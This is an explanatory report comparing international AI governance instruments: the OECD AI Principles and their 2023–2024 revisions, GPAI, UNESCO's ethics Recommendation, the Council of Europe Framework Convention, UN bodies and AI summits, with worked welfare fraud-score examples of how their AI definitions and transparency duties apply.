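# The OECD AI Principles and the AI work of UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the United Nations and the AI summits

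## The organisations and their texts

The OECD AI Principles are ten standards for artificial intelligence (AI), five on how people build and use AI systems and five on government policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy, adopted them in May 2019. No group of governments had agreed on a standard for AI before. UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the United Nations and a series of AI summits have since produced their own texts and bodies, often with the same governments taking part.

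### The OECD's Recommendation

The principles form the core of a legal instrument, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council is the OECD's governing body, and every member country has a seat on it. It can issue Decisions, which bind all members except those that abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding. A Recommendation is a political commitment, and the governments behind it are expected to "do their best to implement" it. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI regulation, notes that this Recommendation creates no enforcement powers or penalties and that each government decides for itself how to apply it.

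In an update for ministers, the OECD (2025) counted about 270 legal instruments in force, the vast majority of them not binding. Its legal directorate credits the instruments' high level of implementation to evidence, consensus, practical toolkits and regular reviews. The OECD is assessing its own work here, but consensus plausibly does help, because governments have less reason to ignore a text they could have blocked.

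The OECD Council also invites countries outside the OECD to sign up. A government that has formally done so, whether or not it is a member, is called an "adherent". AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first 42: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. White & Case counted 46 by July 2021. By then Colombia and Costa Rica had joined the OECD, and Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had become adherents as non-members.

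The best current figure for the number of adherents is 48. The OECD (2024) announced 47 in May 2024, with the European Union as a new adherent. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reports that the kingdom joined in June 2025 and is one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which matches a count of eight non-member countries, the EU and Saudi Arabia. The OECD's overview page gives 47, probably because it has not been updated to include Saudi Arabia. On either figure, the list has hardly grown since 2021.

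The ten principles come in two sections. The first applies to everyone involved with AI, and especially to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate it:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and keep a capacity for human oversight.
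- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them.
- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for how their systems function, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase.

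The second section is for governments, which should:

- invest in AI research and development;
- foster an inclusive "ecosystem" of data, computing power and shared knowledge;
- shape a policy environment that leaves room for experiment and works together with other countries' rules;
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market;
- cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

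The OECD AI Principles use "should" throughout and repeat the phrase "as appropriate". The drafters wanted a standard flexible enough to outlast the technology of 2019. The loose wording also makes the text easy to sign and breaches hard to identify.

### How the text came about and changed

The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), now the Digital Policy Committee, is the OECD committee of government delegates responsible for the Recommendation. In May 2018 it agreed to form a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

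The abbreviation AIGO has referred to two different bodies. In 2018 and 2019 it meant the informal expert group. Since 2022 it has meant the Working Party on AI Governance, a standing body under the committee. The working party writes guidance on the principles and reviews how governments apply them, and it is nearly always what people mean by AIGO today.

A month after the adoption, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in Osaka and welcomed the "G20 AI Principles", which their governments had drawn from the OECD text. This brought the OECD's language to China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, none of which had adhered to the Recommendation. These five countries made a weaker commitment than the adherents, because they welcomed the principles at a summit but did not join the OECD's system of reporting and review.

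The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced the definition of an "AI system", partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. On 3 May 2024 ministers adopted a wider revision. It added:

- misinformation and the integrity of information;
- misuse, and uses that a system's makers did not intend;
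- safe ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm;
- responsible business conduct, including cooperation with suppliers and users;
- environmental sustainability;
- cooperation between jurisdictions on "interoperable" rules, meaning rules that work together across borders.

The revision also specified what information AI actors should provide about their systems. It moved risk management and traceability from the safety principle to the accountability principle. It kept the ten-part structure but gave some principles longer headings. For example, a heading about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values replaced "Human-centred values and fairness".

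The 2024 revision drew on a review that the OECD (2024) prepared for ministers. In 2017 only a few countries had a national AI strategy; by January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had one. The OECD's database then held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and the OECD took this as a sign of commitment to the principles. This is weak evidence, because governments report the initiatives themselves and many would surely have written an AI strategy after 2019 even without the OECD. There is better evidence of influence where officials said they had used the principles, as those in Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye did for their national strategies.

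### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018, while the OECD's experts were still at work, Canada and France announced an "International Panel on AI". It became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fourteen countries and the EU founded in June 2020. GPAI brought governments and experts together on practical projects. The OECD, which had many of the same members and was also working on trustworthy AI, hosted GPAI's secretariat.

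They merged in July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi under India's chairmanship. The joint body kept the GPAI name and began with 44 countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The OECD now counts 46 member countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU also takes part.

All GPAI members have equal standing, which matters most to countries such as India that have no seat on the OECD Council. Ministers meet in a GPAI Council. A plenary meets twice a year, approves the work programme and decides on new members by consensus. More than 500 experts contribute, and GPAI has centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. The terms of entry nevertheless tie GPAI to the OECD. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new country must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it is active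 on responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Saudi Arabia adhered in 2025 and joined GPAI eight months later.

GPAI's membership still differs slightly from the list of adherents to the principles. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have adhered to the principles but do not belong to GPAI. India, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI but were not on the OECD's list of adherents at the end of 2023.

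### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has 194 member states and a mandate that includes the ethics of science. In November 2021 its members, then 193, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation), which is not legally binding. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO helps governments apply the text through national assessments, such as the *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), which it produced with Thai institutions. Thailand has not formally adhered to the OECD AI Principles.

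The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, including Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. It is separate from the European Union, which has 27 members, makes law for them and passed its own AI Act in 2024. Every EU country also belongs to the Council of Europe, and the two organisations share a flag. The Council of Europe's mandate is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 5 September 2024 it opened for signature a treaty on AI in those three fields, the Framework Convention, which its Parliamentary Assembly describes as the first international treaty of its kind. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States and Israel were among the first to sign, as was the EU in its own right.

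A treaty creates duties under international law, whereas the OECD and UNESCO texts are what lawyers call "soft law". Governments promise to follow those texts, and one that fails to do so faces difficult questions in a review but has broken no legal duty. A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join. The full obligations begin only when the state has ratified the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament, and the treaty has entered into force. A government that signs the Framework Convention but never ratifies it is therefore not bound to carry it out.

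Soft law is quicker to change than a treaty. The OECD's committee approved the new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it 23 days later. Changing a treaty can take years, because states have to negotiate an amendment and then accept it one by one. Governments also tend to put more into a text that does not bind them, but nobody can hold them to it in law.

### The United Nations and the AI summits

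The UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) for twelve months from 26 October 2023 to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. It had 39 members from 33 countries, whom the UN chose from more than 2,000 nominations. They served "in their personal capacity" (United Nations, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*), so their final report of September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, did not bind any government. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, has since created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue, a forum for governments and other participants, first met in July 2026.

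The AI summits have no charter, no fixed membership and no permanent secretariat. Each host government sets the guest list and agenda. The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Meetings followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the subject widened from safety to include economic opportunity and development.

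| Body | Members | Text | Date | Legal force | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries; 48 adherents to this text, counting the EU | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (OECD AI Principles) | May 2019; revised November 2023 and May 2024 | Not binding; political commitment | Innovation and trust in AI, with respect for human rights and democratic values |
| G20 | 19 countries and the EU in 2019 | G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | Not binding | Human-centred AI, in the OECD's terms |
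| UNESCO | 194 countries | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | November 2021 | Not binding | Ethical AI that respects human rights and dignity |
| Council of Europe | 46 countries; the treaty is also open to others | Framework Convention | Opened September 2024 | Binds states that ratify it | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN Advisory Body | 39 experts from 33 countries | *Governing AI for Humanity* | September 2024 | None; expert advice | Recommendations for international governance of AI |
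| AI summits | Whichever governments the host invites | A separate statement at each summit | November 2023, May 2024, February 2025, February 2026 | Not binding | First the safety of advanced AI, later also its benefits and spread |

The Council of Europe has 46 members, GPAI has 46 countries, and the old count of OECD adherents was also 46. The three lists are easy to confuse, but they are different.

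The organisations' memberships overlap heavily, however. Of the 38 OECD members, 27 also belong to the Council of Europe, and nearly all belong to UNESCO. France belongs to every organisation in the table, helped to start GPAI and hosted the Paris summit. The meetings are also connected. GPAI's ministers met on the margins of the New Delhi summit, and Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026) records that the OECD's Secretary-General spoke there.

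Governments continue to work on AI through several bodies because each has a different mandate. The OECD treats AI as a matter of economic policy, UNESCO as one of ethics, science and culture, and the Council of Europe as one of rights that a court may have to protect. Only the UN can offer nearly every country a seat. Different ministries within a government often send the delegates, and each has its own reasons to want AI on the agenda of the organisation it knows best. The OECD's Council anticipated this in 2019, when it told its committee to take account of work elsewhere, including at UNESCO and the Council of Europe. Seven years later, in its written advice on the first Global Dialogue, the OECD urged the new forum three times to avoid duplicating what others already do.

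## How the OECD definition of an AI system spread

A standard or treaty on AI applies only to what counts as AI, so each organisation had to decide what the term covers. The OECD adopted a definition in 2019 and rewrote it in November 2023. The Council of Europe and the EU adopted the new wording with small changes, and the UN Advisory Body cited the OECD definition. UNESCO chose in 2021 not to fix a definition.

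The OECD defined an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible to write rules about. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that explains the definition, AI and other software lie on a continuum, and the OECD does not claim to have found a sharp boundary between them. Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, still uses textbook AI methods, but the general public no longer thinks of it as AI.

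### The wordings of 2019 and 2023

| Element | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Inference | (nothing) | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
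| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

Under the 2019 wording, people had to define the system's objectives. This suits a game-playing program whose developer writes the goal into the code, but it suits a large language model badly, because the model learns its objectives by imitating human writing and from people's ratings of its answers, and its engineers may not know what those objectives are. Hand-written rules can also leave an objective implicit. For example, a driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights, while the purpose of avoiding accidents is not written in the program. The OECD therefore removed the words "human-defined". Even without them, it holds that humans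 are ultimately responsible for harm and that the definition does not settle who is liable.

Inference is the most important addition because nothing else in the definition separates AI from ordinary software. A payroll program is also machine-based, has an objective and produces decisions that affect the world. When the OECD announced the new wording, it explained inference as something that happens in use, as when an image-recognition system computes a label from a picture's pixels. In the explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published the following March, "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to building the system, when developers or their software derive a model from data.

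The OECD added the word "content" with generative AI in mind. The addition was not strictly necessary, because the OECD regards a generated text or image as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, but most readers would not have known that. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical", because virtual environments are also real.

Adaptiveness means that a system can keep changing after release, as a speech recogniser does when it adjusts to its owner's voice. Under the definition, systems only have to "vary" in adaptiveness, so one that never changes can still qualify. Adaptiveness matters to regulators because a safety check at release may no longer hold once the system has changed.

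Delegates decided to update the definition ahead of the rest of the OECD's five-year review of the Recommendation. They had already begun work on the review's report, which the Council had asked for by May 2024. The OECD said that the definition had to stay technically accurate, especially about generative AI, and that a quick update would help align it with rules being prepared elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan. It said this would also reinforce its "foundational position" in international AI governance.

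The second reason better explains the hurry, because the EU and the Council of Europe were both close to settling their own texts and could not wait. If the OECD already counted generated content as covered, the definition only needed to be clearer on that point, and that change could have been made six months later.

### The Council of Europe's drafts

The Council of Europe had started from a different definition. Its negotiating committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, worked from drafts its chair prepared with the secretariat. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), dated 6 January, defined an AI system as "any algorithmic system or a combination of such systems" that used methods from statistics or other mathematical techniques, performed functions people associate with human intelligence,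 such as prediction, classification or translation, and assisted or replaced the judgment of human decision-makers. The draft also referred to the domestic law of each party, so the meaning could have differed from country to country.

The chair's next version was the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 7 July. It kept the opening words and the mention of mathematical methods but dropped the comparison with human intelligence and the reference to domestic law. A system now qualified if it generated "text, sound, image or other content" or if it assisted or replaced human decision-making. A new sentence allowed the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of states that have joined the treaty, to interpret the definition as technology changed. An asterisk marked the whole article as a proposal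 the committee had not yet discussed.

The OECD wording replaced this during the committee's second reading. It appears in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, 40 days after the OECD Council adopted the wording. The new Article 2 had no alternatives, whereas the article on scope still had three competing versions, with further options for national security. The negotiators had therefore largely settled the definition of an AI system before they agreed which AI systems the treaty would cover.

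Article 2 of the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May 2024 differs from the OECD definition in only a few places:

- "artificial intelligence system" stands in place of "AI system", and "means" in place of "is";
- two commas are missing;
- outputs "may influence" an environment, where the OECD has "can influence".

The final sentence, on autonomy and adaptiveness, differs only in spelling out "artificial intelligence". Only the change from "can" to "may" could conceivably affect the meaning, and it is hard to think of a system that one wording would cover and the other would not.

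According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters drew on the OECD definition because they thought highly of the OECD's work and wanted countries to use the same terms, so that governments could apply several AI instruments coherently within one legal system. They described the definition as broad, precise enough for law but abstract enough to last. It applies only to this treaty and is "not meant to give universal meaning" to the term. States may specify it further in their own law, as long as they do not narrow it.

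The OECD attended the negotiations, but so did UNESCO, and the drafters took both organisations' recommendations into account. Which governments took part probably mattered more. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe did, counting the Holy See, and nine of them had already adhered to the OECD AI Principles. So had 30 of the Council of Europe's own 46 members. Most of the governments negotiating had therefore already accepted the OECD definition, while the chair's wording was new. The drafters' list of the stages in a system's life, from planning and design to retirement, also draws on the OECD's work.

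### The EU, UNESCO and the United Nations

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses a close variant of the OECD definition. Under the Act, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which makes clear that adaptiveness is optional.

Two years before the OECD revised its definition, UNESCO (2021) declined to provide a single definition of AI because it "would need to change over time" as the technology developed. Its Recommendation instead describes AI systems by the features that matter for ethics. They can process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically includes reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. A longer passage adds that they combine models and algorithms that enable them to learn and perform cognitive tasks, and lists machine learning and machine reasoning as methods.

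Parts of that passage are very close to the OECD's 2019 wording. UNESCO describes AI systems as working in "material and virtual environments" with "varying degrees of autonomy", where the OECD wrote "real or virtual environments" and "varying levels of autonomy". So although UNESCO rejected a fixed definition, its idea of an AI system stayed close to the OECD's.

UNESCO's reason proved sound, since the OECD definition needed changing after four and a half years. But UNESCO's description has also become dated, because its examples of what AI systems produce include prediction and decision-making but not generated content. The words "such as" do keep the list open. Such a description is also harder for a parliament to copy into a statute than a definition.

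The UN Advisory Body cited the OECD definition only in a footnote to its interim report of December 2023. In comments sent in March 2024, the OECD (2024) suggested that the report define "AI", "AI systems" and "AI governance", and offered its explanatory memorandum for this purpose. The interim report had also listed "building consensus on shared vocabulary and definitions" among the tasks for international governance. In response, the OECD pointed to its existing definitions of AI systems, their life cycle and their risks.

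The OECD tried again with the Global Dialogue, presenting its definition in an April 2026 submission as an internationally agreed reference that the new forum should draw on. That description is fair, since the definition's adherents have accepted it and a treaty has copied it, but most UN members had no part in writing it.

### One fraud score under each text

Suppose a welfare office wants to decide which benefit claims to check for fraud. It could build a tool for this in three ways.

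- **A points table.** Officials decide that a recent change of address is worth two points and a missing payslip three. A computer adds up the points, and any claim with five or more goes to an investigator.
- **A fitted score.** The office gives machine-learning software the records of past investigations, and the software works out how much weight each fact should have.
- **An expert system.** Specialists write several hundred rules about households, income and benefits, and a program combines them. It might conclude from one rule that a claimant has an undeclared partner and from another that the partner's wages rule out the claim, although nobody wrote a rule for that particular household.

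| Text | Points table | Fitted score | Expert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 wording | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 wording | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe drafts, January and July 2023 | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Framework Convention, with its explanatory report | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

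The fitted score clearly counts as an AI system because the software derives a model from past cases, which is inference in the OECD's sense. It would count even if the office froze the weights on the first day.

The points table is much harder to classify. It meets the 2019 wording, because it is a machine-based system that makes recommendations for an objective that people have set. The 2023 wording adds the test of inference. The better reading is that the table fails this test, although the OECD itself does not say where the boundary lies in such cases. The officials worked out how to get from the facts to the score, and the computer only does the sum. If that were inference, the payroll program would be AI too. One can still argue that the table passes, since the OECD accepts rules as a form of input, includes simple systems and uses the red-light rule as an example.

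The Council of Europe's drafters did distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems" that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which describes the points table exactly. The chair's drafts of 2023 would probably have covered the table, because it uses arithmetic to make a prediction and helps an official make a decision. The negotiators therefore gave up some coverage when they adopted the OECD wording and explained it this way.

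A government could cite the same sentence to exclude the expert system, since people also wrote all of its rules, but that would be a poor argument. The OECD counts knowledge-based systems as AI even when humans supply all the knowledge, because the program may do complex reasoning with it, and the treaty's drafters referred readers to the OECD's memorandum for detail. The explanatory report is also not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The EU AI Act is clearer. One of the recitals that introduce and explain the law excludes software that merely executes human rules but includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge.

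Wrongly losing a benefit does a claimant the same harm whether a points table or an AI system caused the error. The OECD similarly notes that a simple system can still carry risk and may need checking. A welfare office could choose a points table to avoid AI rules, though laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply. States may also go further than the treaty and regulate such tables.

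### What a shared definition achieves

Because the definitions share wording, a company or ministry that has listed its AI systems for one set of rules can use most of the list for another. The OECD warned in 2026 that differing definitions raise the cost of compliance and make it harder to offer a system across borders. This is plausible, particularly for small firms, but the OECD did not estimate the cost.

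Organisations that use the same words can still interpret them differently, because each publishes its own explanation. The OECD has a memorandum and the Council of Europe has an explanatory report. The European Commission issued guidance on the EU's version in February 2025, which a blog reprinted as *Text of EU Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence* (2025). No common body decides between these interpretations.

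Scope clauses make a larger difference. The Framework Convention's drafters wrote that Article 2 "must be read in light of" the treaty's other provisions, which confine the treaty to systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The fitted score falls within the treaty when a welfare office uses it on claimants. If a bank used the same software to check loan applications for fraud, each state could choose how to deal with the risks. If an intelligence service used it to protect national security, the state would not have to apply the treaty. The software would meet the definition in all three cases, and the OECD AI Principles would apply to every user. The OECD expected such tailoring, and its memorandum allows extra criteria to narrow the definition in a particular context.

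The treaty's drafters copied the OECD's words into Article 2 and did not refer to the OECD definition "as amended". If the OECD revises its definition again, the treaty will keep the 2023 wording until its parties change it. Under Article 28, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it, so a single government could block it. The parties can meet and recommend an interpretation, which would be quicker. The July 2023 draft expressly allowed them to interpret the definition, but the drafters had removed that sentence by December.

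The OECD may soon adopt a third wording. It is working on terms for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The present definition covers these systems because it allows for any level of autonomy, so the OECD could address them in separate guidance. If it rewrote the definition instead, governments that have joined both the OECD AI Principles and the treaty would have a new definition of "AI system" under the Principles and an older one under the treaty.

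## What states commit to under the OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts

Governments that support the OECD AI Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation or the Framework Convention accept much the same basic aims: AI should respect human rights, treat people fairly and protect privacy, and someone should be accountable for the results. UNESCO's members agreed to by far the longest list of commitments, all of them voluntary. States that join the Framework Convention take on legal duties but have wide discretion over how to carry them out.

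### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) starts from four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make the values more concrete:

- proportionality and doing no harm;
- safety and security;
- fairness and non-discrimination;
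- sustainability;
- privacy and data protection;
- human oversight and determination;
- transparency and explainability;
- responsibility and accountability;
- awareness and literacy;
- adaptive governance that involves many groups.

Most of these have a counterpart in the OECD AI Principles. The main exception is proportionality, which holds that anyone who wants to use an AI system should be able to justify using one at all, and that the method should go no further than a legitimate aim requires. Public authorities should consider whether AI is appropriate before choosing a system.

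The Recommendation then covers eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. UNESCO goes furthest beyond the OECD here, because it recommends specific measures on subjects that the OECD AI Principles mention briefly or leave out. Governments should, for example:

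- set aside public money for programmes that respond to gender inequality, and include a gender action plan in digital policy;
- examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect endangered languages;
- press technology companies to make local culture easier to find through their recommendation algorithms;
- avoid AI where its environmental harm is disproportionate;
- make sure that humans take the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment;
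- refuse to give AI systems legal personality.

Some of these choices follow from UNESCO's mandate, which includes culture and education. Others reflect its membership, such as the repeated attention to low- and middle-income countries, which the preamble describes as underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics. The text's length is a drawback, because a small ministry could not do everything in the eleven areas and UNESCO did not rank them.

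UNESCO's voluntary Recommendation is stricter on banned uses than the Council of Europe's binding treaty. Under the Recommendation, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the score. The treaty only requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a state may conclude that it needs neither. The OECD AI Principles do not rule out any particular use. Some UNESCO member governments run extensive surveillance systems. They could probably accept the Recommendation's sentence on banned uses because it is voluntary and the text does not define social scoring or mass surveillance.

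UNESCO's adopted Recommendation does not mention the OECD, although an early draft did. The *First version of a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020) listed the OECD Recommendation, the OECD's expert group and the G20 AI Principles among existing frameworks. It also described AI systems as acting in "real and virtual environments" with "varying levels of autonomy", which is almost exactly the OECD's 2019 wording, so the similarity between the two organisations' descriptions of AI is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The November 2021 text replaced "real" with "material" and "levels" with "degrees".

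UNESCO cut the reference to the OECD in the same edit that removed the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and a list of private initiatives, and left a general acknowledgement of work by other organisations. The final preamble names mainly UN and UNESCO instruments. This makes sense for a text that nearly every country had to accept, since most of them had no say in the OECD's text.

### The treaty's duties and exemptions

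The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. A company that runs a benefits system under contract to a ministry is therefore covered in the same way as the ministry. Each state that joins must "adopt or maintain" measures to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations;
- protect democratic institutions, fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely;
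- ensure transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content;
- ensure accountability, equality and privacy, and promote reliability;
- give people whose rights an AI system has violated an effective remedy;
- identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, with testing before first use where appropriate.

The words "adopt or maintain" allow a state to rely on laws it already has. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that administrative measures and non-binding guidance also count. The drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. A country with strong laws on discrimination, data protection and official decisions could conceivably ratify the treaty without passing a new statute. It would still have to examine whether those laws deal adequately with AI, and report to the other parties on what it had done.

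The treaty has three exemptions. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, since that is outside the Council of Europe's mandate. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

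The drafters tried to keep the security exemption narrow. The treaty still covers ordinary police work that does not involve national security, as well as "dual-use" systems when they are used for purposes unrelated to it. A face-recognition tool could be covered when police use it to look for a burglar but exempt when the same officers use it to look for a foreign agent. The state would normally be the first to decide whether a use is exempt, which makes the boundary hard for outsiders to check.

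### The choice over private companies

The Council of Europe treaty requires each state to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of companies acting on their own account, in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary.

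The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had wanted the treaty's public and private sectors treated equally since 2020. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a draft opinion by the Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty, called the different rule for companies "a significant loophole". Private firms develop and deploy many AI systems, and European human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. The declarations would also make it hard to know in advance what the treaty required in a given country. The draft opinion urged every member state to apply the treaty to companies in full.

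Ævarsdóttir also objected to how the negotiators had reached the compromise. A drafting group open only to potential parties settled parts of the text, particularly its scope, at the very end, which left the full committee no time for a meaningful debate.

The drafters defended flexibility by arguing that legal systems differ and that AI has an extremely wide range of uses. In their view, the duty to address private-sector risks binds every party, and only the means vary. They expected states that began with looser measures to develop their approach over time. The flexibility is defensible because a stricter rule might have kept out some of the non-European governments in the talks, which are the main reason to call the treaty global. But a government can meet the duty with voluntary guidelines, in which case a company's customers gain little from it.

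The first declarations differ widely. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be, which is the uncertainty the Assembly's committee had feared.

The committee also proposed narrower exemptions, a duty to create procedures for banning certain uses, and protection for whistleblowers. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the treaty a month later without these changes.

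### Transparency for a benefit claimant

Suppose a welfare office uses a score from a statistical model to choose which benefit claims to check. The score flags a woman's claim, an investigator examines it, and the office stops her payments. Each text addresses what she should be able to find out and do in response.

| | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
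| Information | That she is dealing with an AI system, and enough to challenge its output | That AI informed the decision, and the reasons for it | Enough to contest the decision, where she is entitled to the information |
| Way to object | A challenge to the output | A submission to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision | A complaint to a competent authority |
| Check on the government | OECD reporting and review | Mainly the government's own monitoring, with help from UNESCO | Reports to the Conference of the Parties |
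| Result of a failure | Questions from other governments | Criticism, but no penalty | A breach of international law, but no fine under the treaty |

UNESCO's version would help her most if the government followed it. Under it, she should be told about the score whenever AI has "informed" a decision, and she should be able to put her case to a person with the power to correct a mistake. The treaty covers decisions "substantially informed" by AI, so the office could argue that the score only selected her claim and that the investigator's findings decided it. That argument would be weak if the investigator had relied heavily on the score, but stronger if the investigator had found the evidence independently.

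The treaty also has qualifications that the table leaves out. A state must provide remedies only as far as its other international obligations require, and it gives affected people information only "where appropriate and applicable". For example, a government might withhold some details of a fraud score to stop people from gaming it. UNESCO similarly allows states to balance transparency against aims such as privacy and security.

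Enforcement is weak under all three texts. The OECD can compare governments' policies and report on them. UNESCO recommends that states monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently" and suggests options such as an ethics commission or an observatory. UNESCO's constitution separately requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO can order the welfare office to reopen the woman's case.

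The treaty's follow-up is firmer on paper. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on its measures for both public authorities and private companies. The Conference of the Parties decides the format of these reports. It can recommend how to interpret or apply the treaty and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot impose penalties, and the treaty does not create a court. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The Assembly's committee wanted to guarantee these bodies the power to investigate and to act on complaints, but the final text leaves their exact powers to each state.

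So the claimant's best route would be through her own country's courts. If that country is a member of the Council of Europe, she might eventually reach the European Court of Human Rights, but only by relying on the much older European Convention on Human Rights.

### Where the organisations worked together

The treaty negotiations provide the clearest evidence of cooperation. OECD and UNESCO representatives attended alongside 68 representatives from civil society and industry, and the drafters drew on the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit. But the drafting group admitted only potential parties to the treaty, so neither organisation would have taken part when governments settled the rule on private companies. The OECD supplied the treaty's definition of AI, but there is no comparable sign that it shaped the treaty's scope.

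In September 2021 eight organisations launched GlobalPolicy.AI, a website that brought together their work on AI. They were the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Inter-American Development Bank, the World Bank and the United Nations. Such a site helps officials find material, but it gives nobody the authority to divide the work among the organisations.

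In October 2024, the OECD and UNESCO published a joint toolkit on AI in the public sector for the G7 group of large advanced economies, then under Italy's presidency. It gives officials practical guidance and examples from G7 governments. The two organisations probably wrote one guide instead of two partly because the same few governments belonged to both and had asked for a single product.

### Two sets of monitoring tools

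The two organisations have built separate tools for tracking what governments do. The OECD has a database of national policies, an index for comparing countries and a toolkit to help governments choose policies. UNESCO has readiness assessments and an online observatory that publishes country profiles.

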